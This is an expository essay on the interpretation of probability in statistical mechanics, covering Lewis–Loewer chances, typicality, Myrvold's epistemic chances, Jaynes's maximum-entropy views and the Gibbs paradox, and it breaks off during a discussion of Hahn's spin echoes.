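Lewis thought that deterministic laws leave no room for chances other than zero and one. Loewer pointed out that Lewis's reasoning suggests otherwise. Adding the exact initial microstate to the dynamical laws would give a complete description of the world, but an impossibly long one. Adding the Past Hypothesis and a uniform distribution instead gives a short description that still allows many predictions, so these additions may well belong to the best summary. Frigg and Hoefer (2015), in *The best Humean system for statistical mechanics*, also argue that chances of this kind are compatible with determinism and can serve as the probabilities of Boltzmann's theory.

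Frigg had earlier argued that the uniform distribution does not win Lewis's competition, because a distribution concentrated around the actual initial microstate would fit history better. If it covered a thousandth of the volume, for example, it would make the actual history a thousand times more probable. In his second article on the subject, Meacham considers this objection and another, that the Past Hypothesis might be very complicated to state in terms of fundamental properties such as mass and charge. He thinks both may succeed against Lewis's original account. Loewer responds by requiring that the summary also be useful to beings like us. Saying where to centre the concentrated distribution would require saying where the actual microstate is, which is as hard as giving the initial conditions, so the uniform distribution is more useful.

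On Loewer's account, laws may seem to depend on human interests. Meacham replies that simplicity and informativeness raise the same difficulty, so the problem is no greater for Loewer than for Lewis. The comparison is fair, but it implies that neither account is obviously free of human interests, which weakens the contrast with Jaynes.

Meacham's more serious criticism is that explanations look circular if laws only summarise regularities. We usually explain a regularity by citing a law, but on this view milk mixes into coffee partly because things like milk and coffee mix. Meacham does not regard this as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about what a statistical explanation is. He also notes that one could keep Loewer's chances while holding that the dynamical laws do more than summarise regularities.

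The philosopher John Earman also questioned the cosmology, arguing in 2006 that the Boltzmann entropy of the early universe has no well-defined value in the universes described by general relativity. Even if it does, total entropy can rise while entropy falls in a small part of the universe, such as the inside of a refrigerator, so the Past Hypothesis cannot by itself explain what happens in a particular cup. One could instead apply the low-entropy condition to the cup itself, from the moment it becomes more or less isolated. Albert calls this "sheer madness", mainly because the cup's microstate at that moment is already the result of earlier events, so we are not free to postulate a new distribution for it. Frigg replies that this argument assumes the laws of mechanics apply to everything, including the person who pours the milk, which not everyone accepts. Dorst argues that recent versions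 of the best-summary account make the Past Hypothesis unnecessary even for those who share Lewis's view of laws.

### Nearly all microstates

The fourth account, defended by the physicists Sheldon Goldstein and Joel Lebowitz among others, tries to do without probabilities, including those of individual microstates. A kind of behaviour is typical if nearly all the microstates of a system, measured by volume, produce it. On this account, milk mixes because mixing is typical of cups into which someone has just poured milk.

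The quantum version is stronger because the results of measuring part of a system can have probabilities even when the state of the whole is known exactly. In the usual understanding, a quantum system's wave function is all there is to know about it, but a part of the system need not have a wave function of its own. For example, two particles can be in a joint state in which they always point in opposite directions, one up and one down, though neither has a definite direction. Even for someone who knows this state, the probability that the first particle will point up is one half. Physicists describe a part of a system by a density matrix, which gives the probability of every result of every measurement on that part alone.

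Suppose a small system is in weak contact with a large bath, and the two together have a wave function whose total energy lies in a narrow range. For nearly every such wave function, the small system's density matrix is very close to the canonical one, a result called canonical typicality. Sandu Popescu and colleagues gave a simple bound in 2006. If the small system has d independent states and the whole has D, the average distance between the small system's density matrix and the expected one is at most d/(2√D), where distance means the largest difference in the probability of any measurement result. For a two-level particle in a whole with 2¹⁰⁰ states, about as many as 100 such particles have, the bound is less than one part in 10¹⁵.

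The two-level particle would therefore have a 27 per cent probability of being in its upper state even if someone knew the exact wave function of the particle and its bath, so that probability cannot come from ignorance of the wave function.

Igelspacher and colleagues extended the result in 2026 to systems whose numbers of particles can change, either because particles enter and leave or because they react. Reactions are the harder case. In a reaction where one molecule of A and one of B combine to form C, none of the three numbers stays constant. If 1,000 molecules of A and 800 of B react 300 times, there will be 700 of A, 500 of B and 300 of C. But the number of A minus the number of B is still 200, and the number of A plus the number of C is still 1,000. Igelspacher and colleagues therefore describe the system by its conserved quantities Q₁, Q₂ and so on, including energy, and restrict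 each to a narrow range. For nearly every wave function that satisfies these restrictions, the density matrix of a small region is approximately

exp(λ₁Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + …) / Z

where the Qs now refer to the region alone, and the λs are numbers fixed by the values for the whole. The grand canonical distribution is a special case. The derivation assumes that each quantity for the whole is roughly the sum of its values inside and outside the region. The region must also be much larger than a molecule, and its shape must not be so frayed that too much of it lies near the surface.

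Jaynes obtained this formula by maximising entropy with several known averages. Igelspacher and colleagues do not dispute that his calculation gives the right formula, but they think it is not a satisfactory justification. It suggests that the density matrix represents the knowledge of someone who knows only the averages, whereas typicality gives a physical reason why the region's actual state is close to that matrix. Their derivation also explains why the averages to use are those of the conserved quantities. In Jaynes's calculation, that information has to come from somewhere else. Jaynes could reply that it belongs to the physical part of the theory, which is separate from his calculation.

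### Is "nearly all" a probability?

We can say that nearly all of a region's volume has some property without mentioning probability, just as we can say that most of the Earth's surface is water. But the choice of measure matters. An almost even split between heads and tails is typical if every sequence of tosses has equal weight, but not if every number of heads has equal weight, as it does for the second of Myrvold's coin-tossers. Igelspacher and colleagues acknowledge that "typical" refers to a probability distribution, which is uniform over the allowed wave functions. They hold that thermal equilibrium by its nature behaves as most wave functions do, so we can learn how it behaves by studying most wave functions. They do not interpret the distribution as a rational guess.

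The standard measure has good physical support, since the motion preserves it and any reasonably smooth alternative gives nearly the same answers. Getting from "nearly all microstates lead to mixing" to "this milk will mix" is harder, because the dynamical laws also allow the exceptional microstates. *Probability in Deterministic Physics* argues that a theory which only lists the possible histories gives us no reason to expect one over another. To ignore the possibility that all the air will gather in a corner of the laboratory, we have to regard it as improbable, and the laws of motion alone do not make it so. The paper concludes that any predictive theory must include a measure over its possible states, and that this measure is an empirical claim about what turns up in typical collections of systems.

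However, as with the milk in coffee, we need to assume only that systems hardly ever start in regions with a negligible share of the volume. A region's probability need not exactly equal its share.

Igelspacher and colleagues also show that a quantum system approaches equilibrium from every initial wave function in the allowed range, not just nearly every one, if its energy states meet a condition called the eigenstate thermalisation hypothesis. Roughly, this condition says that each state of definite energy already looks thermal if one examines only a small part of the system. The claim then needs no exceptions for unusual initial states, but it depends on a physical assumption about the energy states instead. Even so, a finite system will eventually return close to its starting state, so it can be in equilibrium only most of the time.

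### Probabilities from quantum mechanics

The 27 per cent in the quantum version is a probability of a measurement result, given by the ordinary rules of quantum mechanics. This suggests that all the probabilities of statistical mechanics might be quantum in origin. Myrvold describes this idea as one option for those who want physical chances but cannot find any in classical mechanics.

Quantum uncertainty is large enough to matter in a gas. A nitrogen molecule in a room travels about 70 nanometres between collisions. Even if its initial position and speed are as definite as quantum mechanics allows, its position is uncertain by about 0.6 nanometres when it reaches the next molecule, which is more than its diameter of about 0.4 nanometres. Classical mechanics therefore cannot determine the outcome of the next collision, let alone where the molecule will be a second later, after several billion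 collisions.

In *Time and Chance*, Albert suggested that quantum chances could make a probability distribution over initial microstates unnecessary. He used the theory of Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber, in which each particle's wave function collapses to a narrow region at random moments. A single particle collapses only once in hundreds of millions of years, but a cup of coffee with milk has so many particles that about ten billion collapses would occur every second. Since the abnormal microstates are thinly scattered among normal ones, a random jump from an abnormal microstate almost always leads to a normal one. The milk would then be overwhelmingly likely to mix, whatever microstate it started in.

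Small systems pose a difficulty because they also reach equilibrium. A gas of 100,000 nitrogen molecules would spread through a small box in a fraction of a second, but a collapse would happen in it only about once a century, so collapses cannot be why it spreads. They might still explain why the milk spreads through the cup, but it would be odd if milk and a small quantity of nitrogen spread for different reasons.

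Other versions of the proposal place the quantum probabilities at the beginning of the universe. If cosmology picks out a single initial quantum state, the Statistical Postulate has no range of initial states to assign probabilities to, and the probabilities of later events would all come from quantum mechanics. This removes one of Albert and Loewer's three assumptions but still relies on a special initial state to explain why entropy was low in the past.

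Whether any version of the quantum approach yields chances depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. Meacham gives the example of David Bohm's theory, in which particles always have definite positions and move deterministically. Its probabilities are distributions over unknown initial positions, so they raise the same questions as those of classical statistical mechanics. Myrvold thinks the appeal to quantum mechanics is unnecessary in any case, because a notion of probability that combines credences with the dynamics is enough in classical physics.

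## Probabilities that the dynamics makes independent of the starting belief

Myrvold's alternative to chances and credences starts with people's beliefs about a system's initial state and uses the laws of motion to work out what those beliefs imply about its later states. For some systems, people who start with very different beliefs come to agree about whatever they can measure. The physiologist Johannes von Kries had the idea in 1886, the mathematician Henri Poincaré worked it out for roulette in the 1890s, and Eberhard Hopf analysed it in more detail in the 1930s. Mathematicians call it the method of arbitrary functions, because the starting distribution can be almost any function.

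### A wheel with 38 sectors

Suppose a wheel has 38 equal sectors, alternately red and black, and a fixed pointer beside it. Someone spins it, and the total distance it turns determines which colour ends up at the pointer. A gambler does not know the distance, but her credences about it form a probability density f(x), where x is the distance in turns and f has a single peak of height M.

The sectors divide the horizontal axis into strips, each w = 1/38 of a turn wide and alternately red and black. Let a\* be the largest area over any strip, and suppose that strip is red (if it is black, swap the colours). Going outwards from it on either side, the strips alternate between black and red, so

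P(red) − P(black) = a\* − R − L, where R = r₁ − r₂ + r₃ − …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the areas over the strips to the right, and L is the same kind of sum for the strips to the left. Because the curve has only one peak, these areas never grow as we move outwards. R is therefore at least zero and at most r₁, which is no larger than a\*, and the same holds for L. The whole expression must then lie between −a\* and a\*. Since a strip of width w under a curve of height M has an area of at most wM,

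|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ wM, and so |P(red) − 1/2| ≤ wM/2

A bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 5 turns has a peak of 0.080 per turn. The probabilities of red and black then differ by at most 0.002, so the probability of red is within about 0.001 of 1/2. With a standard deviation of 2 turns, they differ by at most 0.005. These bounds are the same whether the gambler expects 12 turns or 20.

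No tighter bound holds for every single-peaked curve. If someone spreads her credence evenly over 657 sectors, about 17 turns, starting and ending with a red one, she covers 329 red sectors and 328 black ones. She therefore gives red a probability of about 0.5008, which is as far from 1/2 as the bound allows. For a smooth bell curve, the difference from 1/2 is far smaller.

The word "arbitrary" is still an exaggeration. A sector is 0.026 turns wide, so someone who knows the distance to within a hundredth of a turn can often name the colour. Someone who thinks the croupier can always stop the wheel on red has a curve that peaks over every red strip and is zero over the black ones. For curves with several peaks, a theorem by Johannes Kemperman replaces M with half the curve's total variation. Myrvold explains total variation as the total ascent plus the total descent of a hiker who walks the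 curve from end to end. For the person who trusts the croupier to hit red, the bound becomes 1/2, which rules out nothing.

The wheel's motion makes most curves smooth enough. If the wheel turns without friction, an uncertainty of 0.1 turns per second in its speed becomes an uncertainty in its total rotation of 1 turn after ten seconds and 5 turns after fifty. As the curve spreads, its peak falls, which lowers the bound.

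### From the wheel to a gas

Anyone might have guessed 1/2 from the symmetry of the wheel. In his 2021 book *Beyond Chance and Credence*, Myrvold uses a device for which that kind of guess fails. Robertson and Franklin (2024) describe this "parabola gadget" in their review, *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*. A ball starts on the diagonal of a square, moves vertically until it meets a parabola, moves horizontally back to the diagonal, and repeats. If x is its position along the diagonal, from 0 to 1, each cycle turns x into 4x(1 − x).

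Suppose one person considers every starting position equally likely. Her credence that the ball is in the first tenth of the range is 10 per cent at the start, 5.1 per cent after one round trip, and 17.3, 19.7 and 20.3 per cent after the next three. Another person is sure that the ball starts between 0.55 and 0.65, so his credence starts at zero, but after ten round trips it is 20.3 per cent too. Both credences are approaching 20.5 per cent, the value in a U-shaped distribution that the motion leaves unchanged. Very little uncertainty about the starting position is needed. If a hand that shakes by a nanometre places the ball, after 32 round trips the ball is more likely to be in a certain zone near the edge than in another zone twice as large.

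If we knew only that x lies between 0 and 1, maximising the entropy over positions would give each tenth of the range a probability of 10 per cent. Jaynes could avoid this error by taking his weighting of the possibilities from the motion, as he did for a gas. But then the motion determines the right answer, and people who start with other weightings reach it anyway.

Suppose three people look at the same sealed box of gas. Bob knows that the gas was in the left half of the box half an hour ago, Alice thinks it was in the right half, and Charles thinks it had already spread through the whole box. If each could follow the molecules' motions exactly, Bob's and Alice's distributions would by now be extremely fine threads winding through phase space in different patterns. Yet all three would expect the same reading from any pressure gauge or thermometer. This assumes, as Myrvold hypothesizes,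 that once a system has reached equilibrium, no feasible measurement gives any information about its past state.

If the hypothesis is true, the standard equilibrium distribution can replace all three distributions in any calculation about future measurements. It fits on one line, whereas nobody could write down or use Bob's exact distribution. Different pasts can also become indistinguishable before a system reaches equilibrium. In an example from Myrvold's 2014 survey, someone opens a thermos flask and finds half-melted ice in lukewarm water. Probably no feasible measurement could distinguish a flask filled a few minutes ago with nearly the same amount of ice from one filled an hour ago with boiling water and a lot of ice.

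### Epistemic chance

Myrvold calls the probability on which such people agree an "epistemic chance", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. His definition has four ingredients:

- a class C of credences about the initial state that a reasonable person could have, given the information she can get;
- the map T that takes each initial state to the state it becomes at a later time;
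- a set of statements about that later time, typically about the results of feasible measurements;
- a tolerance ε, below which we treat two probabilities as the same.

A statement S from the set has epistemic chance λ if, for every P in C,

|P(the initial state is one that T takes to a state where S is true) − λ| < ε

For the wheel, C could contain every single-peaked curve no higher than 0.08 per turn, S could be "the pointer is at red", and ε could be 0.002. Then λ is 1/2.

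The class C, the choice of statements and the tolerance depend on what people can know, measure and care about, while T depends only on physics. Both are needed for an epistemic chance to exist, but the physics almost entirely determines its value. If the wheel had 39 sectors, with every third one red, gamblers with the same beliefs about the distance as before should agree on a probability of 1/3 for red.

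An epistemic chance also need not match anyone's actual credence, because the wheel may have a hidden brake under some of the sectors, or the calculation may be too hard for anyone to do. Physicists can therefore form hypotheses about the value of an epistemic chance and test them. Myrvold argues that one's credence in an event, on the supposition that its epistemic chance is λ, should also be λ. This corresponds to Lewis's Principal Principle, so frequencies in repeated experiments are evidence about epistemic chances just as they are about ordinary ones.

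This explains how probabilities that physicists introduce because they don't know the microstate can still fail an experimental test. In a 1938 textbook, Richard Tolman postulated that equal volumes of phase space have equal probabilities, and said that only agreement with experiment could ultimately justify the postulate. Myrvold thinks that experiments support the narrower claim that the uniform distribution over a system's macrostate gives the correct probabilities for the results of feasible future experiments. That claim can be true even if the uniform distribution is badly wrong about the microstate.

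Myrvold accepts Albert's point that nobody's ignorance makes coffee cool. He attributes the cooling to the laws of motion, the initial conditions, and whatever prevents natural processes from reliably producing abnormal initial conditions. But the process that brings a system to equilibrium also makes old information about it useless, so an explanation of how the system reaches equilibrium will probably also explain why that information stops being useful.

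### Which differences survive

However long Bob and Alice wait, they will still disagree about some statements. For example, Bob gives probability 1, and Alice probability 0, to the statement that the gas is now in one of the microstates that develop from a gas in the left half of the box. By Liouville's theorem, these microstates fill the same volume as the ones they came from, but in much finer threads. More generally, if the laws of motion can be run backwards, the largest difference between two people's probabilities, taken over all statements, stays constant. An epistemic chance can therefore exist only for a limited set of statements.

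Such a probability also exists only for a limited set of starting beliefs. Someone can consistently believe that a gas is in one of the rare microstates that will take it back into its corner. Myrvold has to exclude this belief as unreasonable, and his reason is that no known process reliably puts a gas into such a microstate. If a machine could do so, it would be reasonable to suspect that someone had used it. This reason avoids the circularity of excluding the belief only because it leads to the wrong probabilities. But it makes the class of reasonable beliefs depend on an empirical fact about how systems start, much like the fact that Albert needed to explain why milk mixes. The fact can be fairly weak, since it is only that no process reliably produces microstates from a set so small and so thinly scattered. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, also bases chances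 on reasonable initial credences and acknowledges that this takes some assumptions about what is reasonable, though he considers them rather weak.

The mathematics is much less complete for gases than for wheels. Hopf studied the conditions under which every smooth starting distribution leads to the same probabilities in the long run. For systems whose motion preserves volume, this happens exactly when the motion is mixing, which means that the microstates from any region eventually spread so evenly that every region contains a fraction of them proportional to its volume. But this result concerns the limit of infinite time, and for a cup of coffee we need probabilities within minutes. For a real gas, Boltzmann's equation gives a rate of approach to equilibrium only if molecules about to collide have practically independent velocities. Myrvold finds it plausible that this holds for a wide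 class of starting distributions, but nobody has proved it.

There are more general results in quantum mechanics. In 2009 Noah Linden and colleagues proved that, for a very broad class of Hamiltonians, a small part of a large system settles into a nearly steady state as long as the state of the whole system combines many energy levels. That steady state doesn't depend on the exact initial state of the surroundings. Myrvold expects similar classical results but describes the whole account as a research programme.

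### Replacing belief with frequencies

Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, uses the same mathematics without credences. He considers the function that maps each initial spin speed to red or black. Within any small but not too small range of speeds, the same proportion leads to red. He calls this property microconstancy and the proportion the strike ratio, which is 1/2 for the wheel. If the distribution of the speeds at which people spin the wheel is smooth, red will come up in about half the spins.

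Strevens doesn't think that the motion alone produces a probability. It also takes a distribution of initial speeds, for which he uses their actual frequencies. But he does not want probabilities simply to be frequencies. In his example, an urn contains equal numbers of red and white balls, but by a fluke 90 per cent of the 10,000 drawings in the history of the universe are red. The simplest frequency account then makes the probability of red 90 per cent, although about half of another 500 drawings would probably have been red. Strevens wants a probability to support such claims about what would have happened, as the physics of the drawings does.

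This version has an advantage over Myrvold's because it does not mention anyone's beliefs, so Albert's objection does not arise. It also assumes less about frequencies than von Mises did, since the frequencies of initial speeds have to be smooth but need not have particular values. For a gas, however, the relevant frequencies are those of the initial microstates of similar samples. No one can observe these, and we again have to decide which samples are similar.

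Wolfgang Schwarz objected that Strevens's earlier book, *Bigger than Chaos*, treats the distribution over initial microstates as given and never says what it represents. Rosenthal, in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*, removes the distribution altogether. Roughly, he defines an event's probability as the proportion of initial states that lead to it, provided that this proportion is about the same in every part of the space that is not too small. The definition fits the wheel well, but it doesn't explain why actual spins should not fall mostly on the speeds that produce red. Myrvold compares attempts to do without an initial probability to getting "soup from a stone", and the comparison seems fair to Rosenthal's definition, though not to Strevens's account, which does start from an initial distribution.

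### Criticism of epistemic chance

The strongest published criticism of the role given to the dynamics is in De Canson's *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2022). It points out that the method's central theorem yields the same kind of probability we start with, whether beliefs or frequencies. If the starting distribution describes beliefs about the wheel's speed, the result describes beliefs about the colour it lands on, so the theorem cannot turn a belief into a physical fact.

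De Canson also rejects Myrvold's claim that the dynamics can make one credence more correct than another. Her example is an urn that contains balls numbered 1 to 6, of which the odd ones are white. Someone who gives each odd ball a probability of 0.1 ought to give white 0.3, even if they have heard from a reliable source that white and blue are equally likely. Otherwise they have two credences in the same state of affairs under different descriptions. Nothing in the urn moves, so the rule that corrects them does not depend on dynamics. De Canson thinks the same rule is enough to correct credences about the wheel.

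In the urn case, someone who gives each odd ball a probability of 0.2 ought to give white 0.6, and nothing will bring the two people into agreement. Two gamblers with different beliefs about the wheel's speed, however, do come to agree about the probability of each colour. De Canson accepts that the method shows this, but attributes the agreement to the fine division of the initial speeds into those that give red and those that give black. She is right that such a division need not involve motion, since people who disagree about where a dart will land would also agree about the probability of each colour if the board had enough thin red and black stripes. In a gas, though, the molecules' motion produces the stripes and makes them finer every second, so the dynamics determines whether people will come to agree and how long it will take. That is enough for Myrvold's definition, which does not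 attribute epistemic chances to the physics alone, but it does not make those chances independent of minds.

The reviewers of his book accept most of the construction but argue about what it achieves. Robertson and Franklin would prefer the name "objectified credences", because the account starts from beliefs, and the word "chance" suggests a more physical explanation than the account gives. They think it explains very well why we should expect milk to mix with coffee, but not why our world is one in which such things mix.

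They have a similar reservation about Myrvold's treatment of time. He avoids the false retrodictions of the uniform distribution by using it only for predictions. For the past, we have records such as photographs and memories. A faded photograph is far more probable if it used to be a bright one than if it was once a pile of dust, so we don't need a Past Hypothesis to tell us that the past was as we remember it. But Myrvold assumes that we have records of the past and none of the future, which Albert and Loewer hoped to explain. He does not claim to explain it, so this is a difference in aims more than a mistake, but he has not replaced everything their Past Hypothesis was meant to do.

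Hoefer (2024), reviewing the book *Beyond Chance and Credence* under the same title, calls its account of objective probabilities in deterministic systems the best so far, but questions how widely it applies. He thinks roulette and probably dice have suitable dynamics. He is less sure that a coin's flight removes enough of the differences between people's starting beliefs, and doubts that the many ways of shuffling cards do. The probabilities of car accidents, cancerous mutations in lung cells and genetic recombination probably fall outside the account too. Hoefer thinks that chances based on the best summary of actual events, like Loewer's, may cover more of these cases. The limitation matters little for thermodynamics, because the account was designed for processes like equilibration.

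### A stand-in for the maximum-entropy distribution's usual readings

Suppose a box contains 100 molecules, and Bob knows they were all in the left half a minute ago. The maximum-entropy distribution for the box's present energy and volume gives a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to the set of microstates the gas could have reached from there. Bob gives this set probability 1, so the distribution does not describe his credences. It does not describe the chances of the microstates either, because the gas did start in the left half and so has no chance of being outside this set. The distribution can still give the right probabilities for what Bob will measure.

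Jaynes could reply that Bob has left out a constraint. If Bob maximises the entropy with the earlier position of the gas included, he gets a distribution whose Gibbs entropy is lower by 100k log 2, or about 69k. This distribution better represents what he knows, but he cannot calculate with it. In practice physicists use the simpler distribution and ignore the gas's history. This is justified because, given how the molecules move, the history no longer affects any feasible measurement. Jaynes's principle does not justify it, because Bob knows the history.

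The standard distribution may sometimes be close to what someone believes. Myrvold argues that when a small system exchanges energy with large surroundings, very different beliefs about the combined system can lead to nearly the canonical distribution for the small one. Someone who is unsure of the exact laws of motion may also have credences that average out to a nearly uniform distribution. So the maximum-entropy distribution can represent someone's credences, but its predictions don't depend on anyone having those credences.

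The account gives less support to the maximum-entropy distribution for Jaynes's die. Tumbling probably does wash out differences in belief about how someone threw the die, so a six has an epistemic chance. But that chance depends on where the weight is inside the die, and tumbling does not remove that dependence. An average of 4.5 is compatible with many positions of the weight, which give different chances of a six, so 0.347 is only an estimate of the chance.

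## Why entropy depends on what the experimenter controls

Epistemic chances exist only for the results of feasible measurements, so they depend partly on what people can do. Jaynes held that entropy also depends partly on this. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), he called entropy "anthropomorphic" and wrote that thermodynamics has no concept of the entropy of a physical system. Most physicists instead regard the entropy of a crystal or a litre of gas as a property of the object, like its energy.

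Jaynes's example is a crystal of Rochelle salt, which becomes electrically polarised when deformed. In one set of experiments, a physicist varies the crystal's temperature and pressure, and the entropy she finds is a function of those two quantities. In another set, she varies the temperature, one component of the strain and one component of the polarisation, and the entropy is a function of those three. He thought it meaningless to ask for the entropy of the crystal without saying which quantities define its state.

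Each set of experiments explores only part of the crystal's behaviour, but we can't define a true entropy that depends on all the quantities together, because there is always some further quantity that somebody could learn to control. Maxwell had already considered the limiting case, a demon that can control individual molecules. As Myrvold explains, the demon would have no use for the distinction between heat and work, and therefore no use for entropy, whose definition relies on that distinction.

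The crystal is only weak evidence that entropy depends on what the experimenter controls, since its two entropies could be parts of one larger function. Mixed gases are stronger evidence, because two people can assign different entropy changes to the same motion of the same molecules.

### Two kinds of argon

Suppose a partition divides a box into equal halves, with half a mole of gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. If the two gases are different, removing the partition lets them mix and raises the entropy by R log 2, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin, where R is the gas constant. The rise is the same for any two different gases, however similar they are. If both sides hold the same gas, the rise is zero. This sudden drop from 5.8 to zero is one form of the Gibbs paradox.

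Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argues that Gibbs had solved the paradox by 1875. The entropy of mixing drops abruptly to zero when the gases are the same, because "restoring the original state" then means something different. When the gases are different, it means getting every molecule that came from the left back to the left, which we can do only by changing something else, such as by lowering a weight. When they are the same, it means only putting the partition back, because nobody could tell the result from what was there before.

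To show that this has physical consequences, Jaynes imagined that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an undiscovered element. Today's physicists correctly predict all their measurements by assigning zero entropy to the mixing of argon with argon. Once Whifnium is available, physicists can prepare pure A1 and pure A2, and they will assign 5.8 joules per kelvin to the mixing of half a mole of each, even if every atom follows the same path as in a mixing before the discovery. Jaynes notes that something close to this happened when isotopes were discovered.

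The extra entropy corresponds to work that an experimenter can extract. Suppose the box is in contact with a heat bath at 300 kelvin, and a Whifnium piston stands beside the partition when someone removes it. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides. A1 cannot pass, so it pushes the piston and expands from half the box to the whole box. This yields ½RT log 2, or about 860 joules, which comes from the bath as heat. To get work from the spreading of A2 as well, Jaynes adds a Whafnium piston, which lets A1 through and blocks A2. The two pistons move apart, with the mixture between them, and together yield RT log 2, or about 1,700 joules. Without such pistons, nobody can get work from the mixing.

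An observer who has never heard of the two kinds of argon would think he had seen a violation of the second law. The argon has the same temperature, pressure and energy as before, yet 1,700 joules of heat have left the bath and turned entirely into work. For the owner of the pistons, the entropy of the argon has risen by as much as that of the bath has fallen. Jaynes concludes that the second law means only that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating the quantities that define it. Someone who sees an apparent violation should look for a quantity they have overlooked.

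But the trick works only once for each pair of bottles. After the gases have mixed, the pistons do no more work until someone uses 1,700 joules to separate the gases. By watching the pistons, the uninformed observer would therefore discover that two boxes of what he calls the same gas can behave differently.

### Knowledge, operations or convention

If entropy depends on what someone knows, that supports the epistemic reading. If it depends on which operations are available, it is a relation between a body and some equipment, and people can be right or wrong about that relation. If it depends on convention, we can learn little about either from it.

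Jaynes thought the dependence on information was obvious. He wrote that the number of fish you can catch is an objective fact, yet it depends on how much you know about fish.

In the argon example, what physicists know is separate from what they can do. A physicist who works out from theory that there are two kinds of argon, but has no Whifnium, can't extract any work. But a pair of pistons will lift a weight whether or not anyone understands why. Their owner does need to know which gas is on which side, because in the wrong order the pistons only press against each other. That single yes-or-no fact can't account for the 1,700 joules. An engine Leo Szilard described in 1929 uses one such fact to extract only kT log 2 of work, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Jaynes says that the greater knowledge in his story corresponds exactly to a greater ability to control the process. He adds that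 physicists who own the pistons can leave them unused, and the old value of zero will still predict their results correctly.

The case for convention comes from counting microstates. If we treat every molecule as an individual, removing the partition doubles the number of positions open to each one, so the entropy k log W rises by R log 2 for a mole even when the gas is the same on both sides. To get zero, physicists divide W by N!, the number of ways of permuting N molecules. Many textbooks justify this by quantum mechanics, in which particles of the same kind are indistinguishable. Dieks (2012), in *Is There a Unique Physical Entropy?*, argues that classical molecules are distinguishable by their histories and that the number of accessible microstates does increase. On his view we divide by N! for convenience, to match thermodynamics, where it doesn't matter which molecule is which.

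Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, regard both entropies as correct. One measures the information needed to identify the exact microstate, and the other measures the information needed to identify it when swapping particles doesn't count as a change. In their example, no two droplets of fat in milk are alike under an electron microscope, but a physicist who studies how milk behaves in bulk can treat them as interchangeable. On this view, an entropy is a relation between a coarse description of a system and a finer one.

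Whether we divide by N! matters once molecules can move between containers. They flow towards the container with the lower chemical potential, defined as −T times the change in entropy for each added molecule. Without the division, the chemical potential of a gas would depend on the size of its container as well as its density, so gas would flow from a small bottle into a large one at the same density, which doesn't happen. Swendsen (2018), in *Probability, Entropy, and Gibbs' Paradox(es)*, also rejects the view that the choice is only a convention, and quotes a claim that experiments on colloids (tiny particles suspended in a liquid) show which definitions of entropy are right. Dieks accepts the factorials where particle numbers vary, but gets them by counting the ways of dividing the molecules between the containers. The remaining dispute is mostly about what to call entropy. We can choose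 which quantities to vary, and experiment then determines how the entropy depends on them.

### A proof from a quantity that never changes

The Gibbs entropy of an isolated gas stays constant, by Liouville's theorem, so many physicists concluded that it could not be the thermodynamic entropy, which rises. The usual remedy was coarse-graining, which divides phase space into cells and averages the distribution within each one. Jaynes objected that the entropy then rises only because of the averaging. In the 1965 paper he used the constancy of the Gibbs entropy to prove the second law.

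1. An insulated gas starts in equilibrium, so the canonical distribution describes it, and its Gibbs entropy equals S₁, the entropy that an experimenter would measure.
2. The experimenter moves a piston or changes a magnetic field. The distribution changes as the molecules move, but its Gibbs entropy is still S₁.
3. The gas settles into a new equilibrium, with a measured entropy S₂. This is the Gibbs entropy of the canonical distribution for the new conditions, which is larger than that of any other distribution with the same average energy. The distribution from step 2 has that average energy if it predicts the energy correctly, so S₁ cannot exceed S₂.

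If a mole of gas expands into a vacuum and doubles its volume, for example, S₂ is 5.8 joules per kelvin above S₁.

Jaynes explained the result with volumes in phase space. Let W₁ be the volume of the region that contains nearly all the microstates in which the gas might start. As the molecules move, this region changes shape but not volume. If the experiment is to give the same final macrostate every time, the region must end up inside the set of microstates in that macrostate. It can fit only if W₁ is no larger than W₂, the volume of that set. Since S = k log W, this means the entropy cannot decrease, which is again the second law. The argument applies to any reproducible process, including one that ends out of equilibrium. "Nearly all" can mean 50 per cent or 99 per cent because, by a theorem of Shannon's, the choice makes no difference to the entropy per molecule in a very large system.

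If W₂ were smaller than W₁, at most a fraction W₂/W₁ of the starting microstates could lead to the final macrostate. For an entropy drop of only a billionth of a joule per kelvin, that fraction is about e to the power of −70 trillion. So a fall in entropy is possible, but nobody could produce it reliably.

Jaynes described W₁ as a measure of our "degree of ignorance" of the microstate when we know only a few large-scale quantities. He also described it as a measure of the experimenter's "degree of control", because someone who can set only those quantities will get a different microstate in the region on each repetition. He thought the second description was perhaps more to the point, and the proof supports him. If the apparatus always produced microstates from one tiny corner of the region, an experimenter who didn't know this would be just as ignorant, but the entropy might fall every time.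 The argument therefore needs a fact about how real gases start, much like the one needed to explain why milk mixes with coffee.

Applying the same steps backwards from the end of the experiment gives the false retrodiction that entropy was at least as high earlier, which troubled Albert and Loewer. Jaynes's argument has a direction in time because experimenters prepare the initial state of an experiment and not the final one.

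### Spin echoes

Jaynes's version of the second law applies only to processes that start from complete thermal equilibrium. He thought an experiment by the physicist Erwin Hahn showed why this condition is necessary.

The protons in a liquid behave like tiny magnets, and in a strong magnetic field slightly more of them point along the field than against it. A short radio pulse can tip their combined magnetisation sideways. The magnetisation rotates around the field direction, about 30 million times a second in Hahn's apparatus, and produces a signal in a coil. The signal soon fades because the field is not quite uniform. In one of Hahn's measurements on water, the field varied by about 0.2 gauss out of 7,000, enough to make some protons rotate several hundred more times a second than others. Within milliseconds the protons point in all sideways directions, and their effects on the coil cancel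 out.

Hahn (1950), in *Spin Echoes*, applied a second pulse, identical to the first, after a time τ. At time 2τ the signal reappeared by itself. Suppose each pulse turns the magnetisation through 90 degrees, and consider a group of protons that turns faster than average by δ radians per second (δ is negative for a slower group). At a time t after the first pulse, and later than the second, the group contributes to the signal in proportion to

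sin(δτ) × sin(δ(t − τ))

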